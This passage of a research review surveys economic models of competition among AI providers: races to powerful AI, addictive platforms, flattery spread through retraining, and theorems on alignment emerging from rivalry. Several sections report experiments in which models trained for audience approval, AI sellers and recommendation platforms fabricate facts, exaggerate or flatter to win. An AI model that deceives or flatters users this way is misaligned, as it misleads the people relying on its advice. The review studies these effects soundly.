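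If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the final level is 0.5. Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.4. That sounds harmless, since the product already exceeds it. But the provider can now add nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist do the work. The arithmetic is:

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.4 | Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
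|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by provider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Provider's profit | 0.1875 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the provider would earn less by relying on it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some minimum below the unregulated level will lower safety if it applies only to the specialist.

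The last column shows their other main result, that suitable safety minimums for both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits. Each company would like the other to do more, but can't trust it to keep a promise once its own work is finished. A law solves this problem, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues leave out rivalry between similar companies, so their result concerns free-riding within a supply chain. They also assume that revenue rises with safety, which is optimistic for qualities that customers can't see. Tsoy finds no backfiring when several firms compete downstream, and attributes the difference partly to how Laufer and colleagues represent costs and bargaining. A weak rule is therefore a possible danger rather than a likely one, and a regulator can reduce that danger by setting requirements for the provider too.

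### Competing for attention

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) contains the model closest to the question of flattery and attachment. In the model, which is about social media and games, platforms are free and earn more the longer people use them. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but once the user has joined, it gives them more reason to spend another minute there. One of the paper's examples is loot boxes, which give video game players random prizes.

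The user sees how addictive each platform is, decides which ones to join, and then divides limited attention among them. A platform therefore has a reason to be less addictive so that the user will join, but also a reason to be more addictive so that the user will stay longer.

The result depends on how scarce attention is. In an example that Ichihashi and Kim plot, the user's benefit from spending attention a on a platform with addictiveness d is 1 − e^−(a − d), and each unit of attention costs the user 0.5. Solving it for two amounts of available attention gives:

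| Attention available | Number of platforms | Addictiveness of each | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.151 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.163 | 0.072 |

A user with only 0.6 units of attention gives all of them to a single platform even if it isn't addictive, so that platform gains nothing by becoming addictive. With two platforms, each can take attention from the other by becoming addictive. The user is then worse off than with one platform, although two platforms with no addictive features would have given a net benefit of 0.218.

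With 1.0 units of attention available, a user of a single harmless platform would stop at about 0.69. The platform makes itself more addictive to get the rest, until the user is about to leave. Competition then helps, because the user can drop a bad platform and keep using the other. In the table, cutting the available attention from 1.0 to 0.6 also leaves the user better off in both markets, which is why Ichihashi and Kim think a limit on usage could benefit people.

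If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, platforms may even want a common limit on them, because companies spend money taking attention from each other and all of them would earn more under a cap. Platforms that charge a price unrelated to usage choose not to make their products addictive. By this reasoning, advertising makes addictive features more tempting for OpenAI than flat subscriptions do.

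Ichihashi and Kim assume that users know what they are joining. People who sign up for an assistant to fix a spreadsheet may not expect to become attached to it. If they don't, the fear of putting them off would restrain the provider less. But some features make a service both better and more absorbing, and in that case Ichihashi and Kim find that competition improves quality.

Economists do not seem to have published a model in which providers choose how sycophantic to be. A model of addictiveness is a reasonable substitute if flattery makes an assistant less valuable but keeps people talking to it. But a sycophantic assistant may not leave people worse off than having no assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that a sycophantic chatbot still made participants' behaviour less polarised on average.

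### Racing to build powerful AI

In race models, companies compete to reach very powerful AI first, and safety means avoiding a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known one. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

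Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added to the danger for nothing. The two effects balance when

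s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams are fully safe. More teams and more enmity reduce safety, while a greater role for skill, meaning a larger μ, increases it. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
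|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Halving the enmity between teams cuts the danger in a race between five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. More information usually makes the race more dangerous, since a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With enmity at e = 0.5 and the importance of capability at μ = 4, the danger falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

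Teams in this race choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a constant rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Firms are pacing when they keep to the speed of safety research and racing when they go as fast as possible.

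In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes cooperation easier. For one set of values they use, of racing and pacing, only racing can last if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, only pacing can last if it is above 1.0, and either can last in between. At 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing. But if its rival races throughout, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit by racing immediately, compared with 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. So each firm may race because it expects the other to.

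Information about rivals makes pacing easier to maintain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' race. If firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices, which makes pacing harder to maintain at intermediate levels of danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, companies can use what they know about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can use it to respond to a broken agreement. Real providers can do this too, so Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion seems the better guide for companies that release models every few months.

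*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also supports the view that more companies mean more danger. In its model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He estimates that three racing laboratories would complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. If they kept racing but each raised the share of its computing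 used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

Gan took the 18-month and 75% assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of competition so that laboratories would choose to race at that speed. His figures are therefore useful for comparing policies within the scenario, but they are not evidence that competition is this strong in reality.

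### Why the models disagree

Competition does not always protect quality, even when customers can see it. Users know what they are getting in both Einav and Rosenfeld's market and Ichihashi and Kim's, but competition always helps them in the first and not always in the second, because the companies earn money differently. In the first, an accurate firm gains share when users choose it for being right. In the second, a platform earns more from each extra minute of use, and by then users are responding to the features that hold their attention. A provider that rates its assistant by time spent or thumbs-up clicks is closer to the platform.

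The effect of competition on safety also depends on who bears the harm. Travel agencies that pay for their chatbots' mistakes compete to make fewer of them. Companies racing to build powerful AI would also suffer from a catastrophe, but Gan points out that each considers only the part of the added danger that falls on itself, while it keeps the full advantage of finishing earlier.

Easy switching helps users when they leave bad service, but people who keep several assistants open give each provider a reason to compete for the next conversation. Ichihashi and Kim find that if people can use only one platform, competing platforms don't make their services addictive, because each has to win the user's whole attention before it can earn anything. This result requires users to choose freely at the start, so it doesn't apply to someone whose assistant already holds years of their history.

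A company's position in the market may also affect its choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This fits the behaviour of the weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, although people playing a game have far less to lose than a company does. Being behind can also lead a company to wait. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model of when to release an AI product, some companies rush to be first and others wait, because the model assumes they can learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves.

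## Does retraining to win users select for models that influence them?

In the economic models of competition, a company chooses how safe or how addictive its product will be. Retraining can produce the same outcomes without anyone choosing them, because it keeps the versions that users rate higher or return to. If a version happens to shift users' tastes in its own favour, it scores well and the provider keeps it.

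### How a test can reward influence by accident

Suppose a provider tests two versions of a model, X and Y, on separate groups of users for eight weeks. Both give equally good advice, but Y also praises the user in every answer. In the first week, users approve of 70% of the answers from each version. By the eighth week, Y's users are so used to praise that an answer without it would seem cold. They now approve of 74% of Y's answers, while approval of X's answers is still 70%. The provider releases Y to everyone and trains its next model on ratings from people who expect praise.

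The engineers can't tell from scores of 74 and 70 whether Y's answers improved or its users changed. Retention has the same weakness, because people who have come to find other assistants cold will keep returning to Y. A longer test makes the problem worse in this case, because the two versions would have tied after one week, and the extra seven weeks give Y's influence time to raise its score.

The provider could test for the difference by showing both versions to people who have used neither. If these newcomers rate them equally, Y's lead probably comes from its effect on its own users. That effect might still be harmless, since a candid assistant could also win people over slowly as its advice turned out to be right. Someone would have to judge the advice by a standard other than the ratings to tell whether the effect was harmful or the advice was good.

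This kind of selection also requires a variant that happens to show the influential behaviour. A provider can interrupt it by testing directly for flattery and rejecting a winning variant that fails, though it has more reason to hesitate if its rivals are training on the same people.

### When rivals retrain on the same people

People who use several assistants carry their expectations from one to another. If provider A's assistant gets them used to praise, they rate provider B's assistant lower, even though it has not changed.

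The following example and its numbers are invented. Flattery runs from 0 to 1, and users like an assistant best when its flattery matches their taste, which starts at 0.2. They divide their time equally between two assistants, A and B, and in each round of retraining their taste moves a quarter of the way towards the average flattery of the two. A's flattery stays at 0.6.

If B starts at 0.2, users encounter an average of 0.4, which is 0.2 above their taste. Their taste then rises by a quarter of that gap, to 0.25. B can either retrain to match the new taste or hold at 0.2.

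| Rounds of retraining | Users' taste if B matches it | Users' taste if B holds at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| In the long run | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A provider that matches its users never flatters them more than they currently like, but it ends up as flattering as A. If B instead keeps its flattery at 0.2, users' taste settles at 0.4. At the start, B matched users' taste exactly and A was 0.4 away. Now both are 0.2 away, so B has lost its advantage. Although B alone loses from its restraint, users benefit, because they meet an average flattery of 0.4 in the long run instead of 0.6.

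Restraint is less of a disadvantage for a provider that people already use a lot. If A supplied only a quarter of the answers people read, their taste would settle at 0.3, closer to B than to A, compared with 0.5 if A supplied three quarters. But if B matches its users, taste drifts all the way to 0.6 in both cases, though more slowly when A supplies only a quarter.

The example doesn't explain why A would stay at 0.6 while it fits users badly. It also keeps the split between A and B fixed, although people would probably use the better-fitting assistant more. If everyone used only the assistant that fitted them best, nobody would use A and taste would stay at 0.2. Some people might tire of flattery instead of getting used to it. The rate of a quarter per round is a guess, and experiments on human preferences would have to measure how much people like flattery to begin with.

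How people divide their time among models depends partly on when each model entered the market. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which ten artificial users chose among seven language models, favouring those that had answered their factual questions correctly. Qwen3, the most accurate model, received 57.8% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it was available from the start, but 36.0% when it joined at the halfway point against the same six rivals. Kim and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the gap comes from users' habits alone. A real provider with an early lead would also collect more ratings and have more influence over what people expect.

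### What is certain if tastes stay fixed

In the flattery example, people's tastes can change but how they divide their time is fixed, whereas in mathematical work on competing learners, people move freely between services and their tastes never change. A learner here is any model that a company keeps retraining on the people who use it.

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups of users who spend more time on whichever service makes smaller errors for them, while each service retrains to reduce its average error on its current users. The paper proves that the total error over all users never rises. The total falls when users move to a service that makes smaller errors for them and when a service improves for the users it has, and no other step in the process can raise it.

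They also proved that in a stable market each group almost always ends up with a single service. The exceptions require two services that are equally good and both ideal for the same group, and a tiny change would break that tie. So if one group of people wants candour and another wants praise, and neither changes its mind, retraining can give each group its own assistant. A candid provider would lose the people who want praise and keep the rest.

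But a falling total error does not guarantee a good result. Dean and colleagues give an example in which a small group with unusual needs shares a service with a much larger group, and the market stays that way even though there is a far better way to divide the groups among services. In their simulation with 50 groups, adding services reduced the total error but left some groups worse off.

Specialisation can also make each model less accurate across the whole population. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated predictors that each retrain on the users who pick them. When four neural networks competed for users who were good at identifying which network was right, each became accurate on one or two of five hand postures and poor at the others. For a simple kind of regression with perfectly informed users, they proved that a competing predictor's average error over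 the whole population can be at least 2k/(k + 1) times that of a lone predictor, where k is the number of competitors. This factor is 1.6 with four competitors and approaches 2 as more join.

More competitors don't always help users in these simulations either. The competitors share a fixed supply of data, so each one learns less as their number grows. In one test, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 competitors and did worse with fewer or more. Dean and colleagues don't model limited data, which helps explain why extra services look better in their work.

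The best number of competitors also depends on how well users can tell which predictor is right for them. Ginart and colleagues' formula represents this ability as a number. At 0, users choose at random, and at 2, they are about seven times as likely to choose a predictor that is right as one that is wrong. People asking an assistant for personal advice may be close to 0. If they choose by how an answer feels, each provider collects data from the people its assistant pleased, whether or not the advice was sound.

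*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) adds loyalty: each user follows a fixed preference for one company part of the time and otherwise picks the most accurate. If loyalty decides at least half of the choices, a provider can end up with a model that is arbitrarily bad for everyone outside its following, even though a single model could have served the whole population well. Those people stay away because the model serves them badly, so the provider can't learn to serve them better.

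A provider whose assistant flatters users would get feedback mostly from people who like flattery, since those who found it tiresome would have left. Its ratings would look excellent, so the provider could miss the flattery's effects.

As a remedy, Narang and colleagues propose training partly on rivals' answers. They had five models use census data to predict whether people in Alabama had a job. One model was right for only about 60% of the population. Its accuracy rose to about 78% after it also trained on the other models' predictions for the people who preferred those models. A model trained on everybody did about one percentage point better. Fifty of the other models' predictions were enough for most of the gain. The method works only if the rivals' answers are good. A provider that trained on a flattering assistant's answers would presumably copy the flattery too, so flattery could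 also spread this way.

A falling total error is good news only if users' tastes are fixed. In the flattery example, if B keeps matching its users, its flattery triples while the average gap between their taste and the assistants they use shrinks from 0.2 to zero. By that measure, the market improves in every round.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether selection produces harmful behaviour in practice. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

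For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two drafts. Twenty customers, voters or social media users, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, each read both and picked one. In the simpler version, the researchers then trained the model on the drafts that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models throughout to stay faithful to the facts they were given.

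With the second method, the trained models beat the originals in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the task and the model. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new messages of each type for problems:

| Task and problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
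| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article gave a figure of at least 78. The audience saw only the two drafts, so it could not check either claim.

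Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou's most striking result, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, means that about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained unsupported figures, up from about 17. Llama's 14.0% rise in misleading sales pitches amounts to three or four extra pitches. The paper's summary pairs that 14.0% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised misleading claims by 5.7%, less than the variation between repeated checks.

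Some of the labels are also broad. The disinformation check counted any figure missing from the source, even if it was true. El and Zou treat populist language as a sign of misalignment, which many voters and politicians would dispute.

The experiment suggests that selecting for an audience's approval can make models somewhat less truthful, even when their instructions require honesty and nobody directly rewards falsehood. The experiment doesn't test whether selection favours models that change people's tastes, because the simulated audience's tastes didn't change. It also doesn't test what happens when rival companies retrain against each other, because each draft competes during training only with another draft by the same model.

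### How far do simulated audiences stand in for people?

One language model played all twenty members of the simulated audience, so their preferences may depend on style in ways that people's don't. Each member had a short biography, and the two that El and Zou print describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The models again learned to win, by slightly larger margins on average, but the side effects were less consistent, so the harm depends partly on which audience is judging. Populist language rose by an average of 19.3% and misleading sales claims by 18.0%. Unsupported figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

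El and Zou also tested one result on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama model and one by the trained version, and said which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, although the same people and products appear many times, so the result is less certain than their statistics imply.

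It does suggest that a model can learn from simulated customers how to persuade real ones, but it provides little evidence on whether people reward deception. GPT-4o found misleading claims in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, which would be about one of the 49. Participants probably preferred the livelier writing in the rest. El and Zou note that real users have other sources of information and can punish a claim they recognise as false, which might reduce the harm.

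### When products are hard to tell apart

Two experiments from July 2026 suggest that sellers are most tempted to embellish when their competitors offer much the same thing. Both use AI sellers and AI buyers in simulated online shops, and neither retrains the sellers.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write listings for products from the catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each model, acting as a seller, saw only some of a product's true attributes, along with its rivals' listings. It could leave the missing attributes out, fill them in correctly, or invent them. The fabrication rate is the share of added attributes that the product's full record does not support.

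Sellers with distinctive products fabricated very little. Fabrication rose sharply when several sellers offered the same products, since only an extra claim could make a listing stand out. Under this pressure, even sellers instructed to be honest had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, and rewording the instruction did not reliably help. Three of the four models that played buyers chose a listing padded with fabricated claims over an honest one for the same product at least 95% of the time.

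Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied exaggeration in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*. A shopper's AI agent asked six platforms for a recommendation and ranked the replies. Two platforms stuck to the evidence and mentioned drawbacks, two balanced benefits against drawbacks, and two were confidently and selectively positive. None was allowed to invent product attributes. The two exaggerating platforms, a third of the total, won 73% to 78% of the first places.

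The clearest comparison is between platforms that recommended the same item and differed only in how they described it. When the platforms' catalogues overlapped little, such contests occurred in 19.4% of shopping requests, and exaggerating platforms won 79.7% of them. When the catalogues were identical, they occurred in 87.3% of requests, and exaggerating platforms won 97.5%. Part of the increase in the win rate may be because, with little overlap, some contests would have included no exaggerating platform. The advantage also varied with the model choosing between the platforms. For sports goods, exaggerating platforms took 78.1% of first places with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but 45.7% with GLM-5.2.

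AI assistants might follow the same pattern. If two assistants give equally sound answers, users may prefer the more flattering or confident one, and as assistants' abilities converge, more comparisons will be between equally sound answers. This inference extends results about shops and AI buyers to assistants and human users, so it is weaker than the numbers make it look.

Both experiments also show that feedback about the truth can change what wins. When Hong and colleagues' agent kept a record of whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the shopper's experience, the exaggerating platforms' share of first places fell to between 36% and 41%. The agent could still choose their recommendations, but it gave less weight to their enthusiasm. Pooling all shoppers' records made this happen sooner. Over the first 50 requests, exaggerating platforms won 39.3% of first places with pooled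 records and 56.7% with separate ones.

Yang and colleagues lowered a seller's rating, and therefore its sales, when customers complained. This protected buyers but barely changed how the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when they also received a short instruction, after each fall in their rating, to reconsider what might have caused it. Fabrication rates then fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two worst offenders. Retraining might make such an instruction unnecessary. If dishonest listings earned less over time, a company that kept its best-selling variants would end up keeping the honest ones.

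For that to happen, customers have to discover the problem. A musician would discover the one Hong and colleagues describe, a guitar clamp that gripped less securely than its description implied. The soundness of personal advice is closer to a credence quality, one that customers can't easily judge even after using the product, so an assistant that gives bad advice may never lose its good ratings.

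## Can competition among misaligned providers serve users well?

Providers that train their assistants on the same people's approval may all develop the same fault. But if each provider's assistant is misaligned in a different way, competition might protect users even though no single assistant deserves their trust. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen under certain conditions, which it identifies. In this analysis, safety means only that advice leads users to the best decision for themselves, so harm to other people doesn't count.

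### How rivalry can replace alignment

A user must choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe, and the best choice depends on facts that the providers' models have more information about than the user does. Each provider has its own reasons to care what the user does. Before any conversation starts, each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will reply to anything the user might write. Collina and colleagues compare this to releasing a trained model, whose weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The user knows the rules, consults the models and then acts.

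Let u(a, y) be the user's utility, a number for how good action a is for the user in situation y, and let U₁ to U_k be the utilities of the k providers. The key condition is that for every action and every situation,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε (epsilon) is the largest error. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the providers' utilities, so the condition means the user's interests lie in or near this hull. No single provider's interests have to be close to the user's.

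Under this condition, the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would provide. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can do better by changing only its own rule. The argument has four steps:

1. Any provider could switch to the advice that a perfectly aligned model would give, and the user would act on it in the same way whoever gave it.
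2. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their gains is zero or less.
3. That weighted average is almost the same as the user's own gain, because the weighted average of the providers' utilities is almost the same as the user's utility.
4. The user's gain from the switch is therefore at most 2ε, with one ε for the error before the switch and one for the error after it. The user must already be doing nearly that well.

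### Opposite biases and shared ones

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical assistants sponsored by drug companies. The numbers here are invented. Of 100 patients, 60 need drug A and 40 need drug B, and only the assistants can tell which. The doctor and each provider get 1 point for each correct prescription. Each provider also gains a point when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses one when the doctor prescribes its rival's. Provider A therefore prefers drug A even for a patient who needs drug B.

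If provider A has no rival, its assistant reveals nothing, the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone, and 60 patients get the right drug. If provider B has no rival, its assistant recommends drug B for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 who don't. That advice is right half the time, which is just enough for the doctor to follow it. The other 20 get drug A, so again 60 patients get the right drug.

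*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) proves a general limit on how much a single misaligned provider can help a user. The user tries to answer a list of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the provider wants the user to answer "yes" as often as possible. When the provider uses its best strategy, the user scores at most 1.5 times what they would have scored without advice. If the answers are unrelated to each other, the advice doesn't improve the user's score at all.

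When the doctor consults both assistants, the points for sales cancel out in the average of the two providers' utilities. What remains is exactly the doctor's utility, so ε is zero. If either provider switched to honest advice, it would correct every mistake, with these effects:

| For each patient who | Provider A | Provider B | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs A but now gets B | +3 | −1 | +1 |
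| needs B but now gets A | −1 | +3 | +1 |

Whatever the mix of mistakes, at least one provider gains by correcting them, so the only stable outcome is that all 100 patients get the right drug. The biases don't have to be equally strong. If a sale mattered only a quarter as much to provider B as to provider A, weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B would still cancel the biases. But at least one provider has to care about correct prescriptions, because if both cared only about sales, the weighted average would not include the doctor's interest at all.

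Providers also have to respond to each other. If each designed its assistant as though it had no rival, a doctor who combined their advice would still be right for only 60 patients. Collina and colleagues prove the same point with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who advise a judge. When the lawyers ignore each other, the judge scores 5/3 out of 2, no better than by convicting everyone.

Now suppose the maker of drug A sponsors both assistants. Every weighted average of their utilities contains the same bonus for drug A, so the user's utility is far outside the hull and the guarantee is of no use. In one equilibrium, both assistants reveal nothing, 60 patients get the right drug, and neither provider has a reason to change. Adding ten more assistants with the same sponsor wouldn't help. There is also an equilibrium in which both assistants reveal everything, because neither can mislead the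 doctor while the other is honest. But both providers earn more when both assistants reveal nothing, so there is little reason to expect honesty.

### What the user has to do

Collina and colleagues prove three main versions of the result, each with different assumptions about the user.

Theorem 1 assumes a perfectly rational user who knows every conversation rule, asks the most useful questions, draws the correct conclusions and chooses the best action. It also assumes that a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to that action, which is true if a model can report all its relevant information.

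Theorem 5 covers users who make mistakes. At each turn the user honestly reports how good each option seems, and at the end they choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(λ × expected utility). With λ at 10, someone choosing between options worth 0.8 and 0.6 picks the better one 88% of the time. The user may then lose 2ε, plus an amount for choosing imperfectly and another for estimating the options imperfectly. The theorem also requires the user's knowledge and the models' knowledge to overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful.

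This version of the theorem guarantees little for conversations of realistic length. Under its formulas, a user with two options needs about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to be 95% sure of estimating each option's value to within 0.1. Real conversations may reach that accuracy much sooner, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

In Theorem 6, the user determines which assistant would give the best results on average and then uses only that one. The loss is again at most 2ε, with no assumptions about what the user could learn from a perfect model. A company does something similar when it tests several models before signing a contract with one provider. The theorem assumes that rejected providers still care about what the user does, which is plausible for a drug company but less so for a provider that earns money from subscriptions. A provider that wants only subscribers has a more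 direct reason to offer the best service, as long as users can tell which service is best.

### How close users are to the hull

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on moral judgements, films and political opinions. For the moral judgements, they told GPT-4.1-mini to act as an ordinary person with common sense and rate 1,000 scenarios, and they treated these ratings as the user's utility. They reworded the instruction 100 times, using each version to imitate an imperfect provider. The best weighted average of the 100 sets of ratings had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single set. When they used people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%.

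The simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single set. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have removed most of them, so the simulated providers probably shared a bias that only carefully chosen weights could offset.

Even independent errors can take many providers to cancel out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many providers are enough if each one tries to match the user's utility but makes random errors. With three actions and five situations, their formula gives 320 providers for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1, and the user could still lose 0.2.

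They also compared survey answers from real people with those of nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did. All these tests measure average error, whereas the theorems depend on the worst case. The tests also involve differences in opinion or wording, which may not resemble differences between companies' commercial interests.

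In a separate simulation of Theorem 6, with up to six providers, the user's utility never fell below the guaranteed level and was often well above it. Adding a second provider usually raised the user's utility significantly. The simulated providers were simple optimisers with fixed tables of utilities, so the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for how companies behave.

### When users want different things

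These theorems represent all users as a single user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends Theorem 6 to many users with different aims. It compares personalized models, which can follow a different conversation rule for each user, with anonymous models, which follow the same rule for everyone. For example, an assistant that remembers its users can be personalized, while a model with open weights is anonymous.

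The condition for personalized models is Weak Market Alignment. Each provider's utility must be approximately a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user. In every equilibrium, every user then does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has the information all the providers share. This holds because a provider can improve its advice to one user without changing what it tells the others.

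Anonymous models can fail under the same condition. To adapt the paper's example, suppose Ana and Ben each want to know which of 20 plots of land has water. Picking the right plot is worth 1 and staying out is worth 0.1, so without information both stay out. Provider 1 gets 1 point if Ana picks the right plot and 2 points if Ben stays out. Provider 2 gets the same points with Ana and Ben swapped.

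| What the providers do | Ana and Ben each get | Each provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals anything | 0.1 | 2 |
| Either one tells everybody | 1 | 1 |
| Provider 1 tells only Ana, and provider 2 tells only Ben | 1 | 1 |

With anonymous models, a provider that revealed the answer would lose a point, so both may say nothing. With personalized models, provider 1 can raise its score from 2 to 3 by telling only Ana. Provider 2 has the same reason to tell Ben. When both do this, each provider's score falls to 1 and their users end up ten times better off.

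For anonymous models, Collina and colleagues assume Strong Market Alignment, under which each provider's utility is close to a weighted sum of users' utilities with no negative weights. A provider may ignore some users but must not benefit from harming any of them, and every user needs at least one provider that cares about them. The result holds if providers can reveal everything they know. Otherwise, a provider can use the first round to ask who the user is, and the user loses roughly the value of one round of conversation.

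This condition assumes that providers have much of the goodwill that competition was supposed to make unnecessary. It is also fragile. In one example, adding a new user whom the provider would rather keep uninformed lowers an existing user's utility from 1 to 2/3. If models are personalized for each user, a new user doesn't weaken anyone else's guarantee.

Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against survey answers, with political groups as users and language models as providers. The fitting error was 30% to 40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one. For anonymous models, the guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when providers give a group less weight. For the worst-served group, this factor was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Even at 7, an error of 0.1 would allow a loss of 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding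 one or two models reduced the factor by orders of magnitude.

### Can users see what each provider is doing?

All these results require users to know each provider's conversation rule, or at least how well it would serve them. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where users learn this only from experience. Platforms can exaggerate how well an item suits a user, and the user discovers the truth only about items they choose. If nobody tracks past exaggeration, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim a perfect match, because a platform that toned down its claims would only lose customers. Since the claims are all the same, users in effect choose at random.

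Zheng and colleagues then simulated users whose software agents remembered how much each platform had exaggerated. After 64 rounds, the average user was worse off than if they had stayed with their original platform. After 4,096 rounds, the average user was better off by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about a third of users were worse off. In a market built from Amazon product data, the average effect was too close to zero to call a gain or a loss.

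Those users learned the exact value of each choice they made, which people who ask for personal advice rarely do. Rhetoric can also sway real users when a perfectly rational user would discount it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training language models only to be persuasive substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward was highest for whatever shifted beliefs most, whether or not it was honest.

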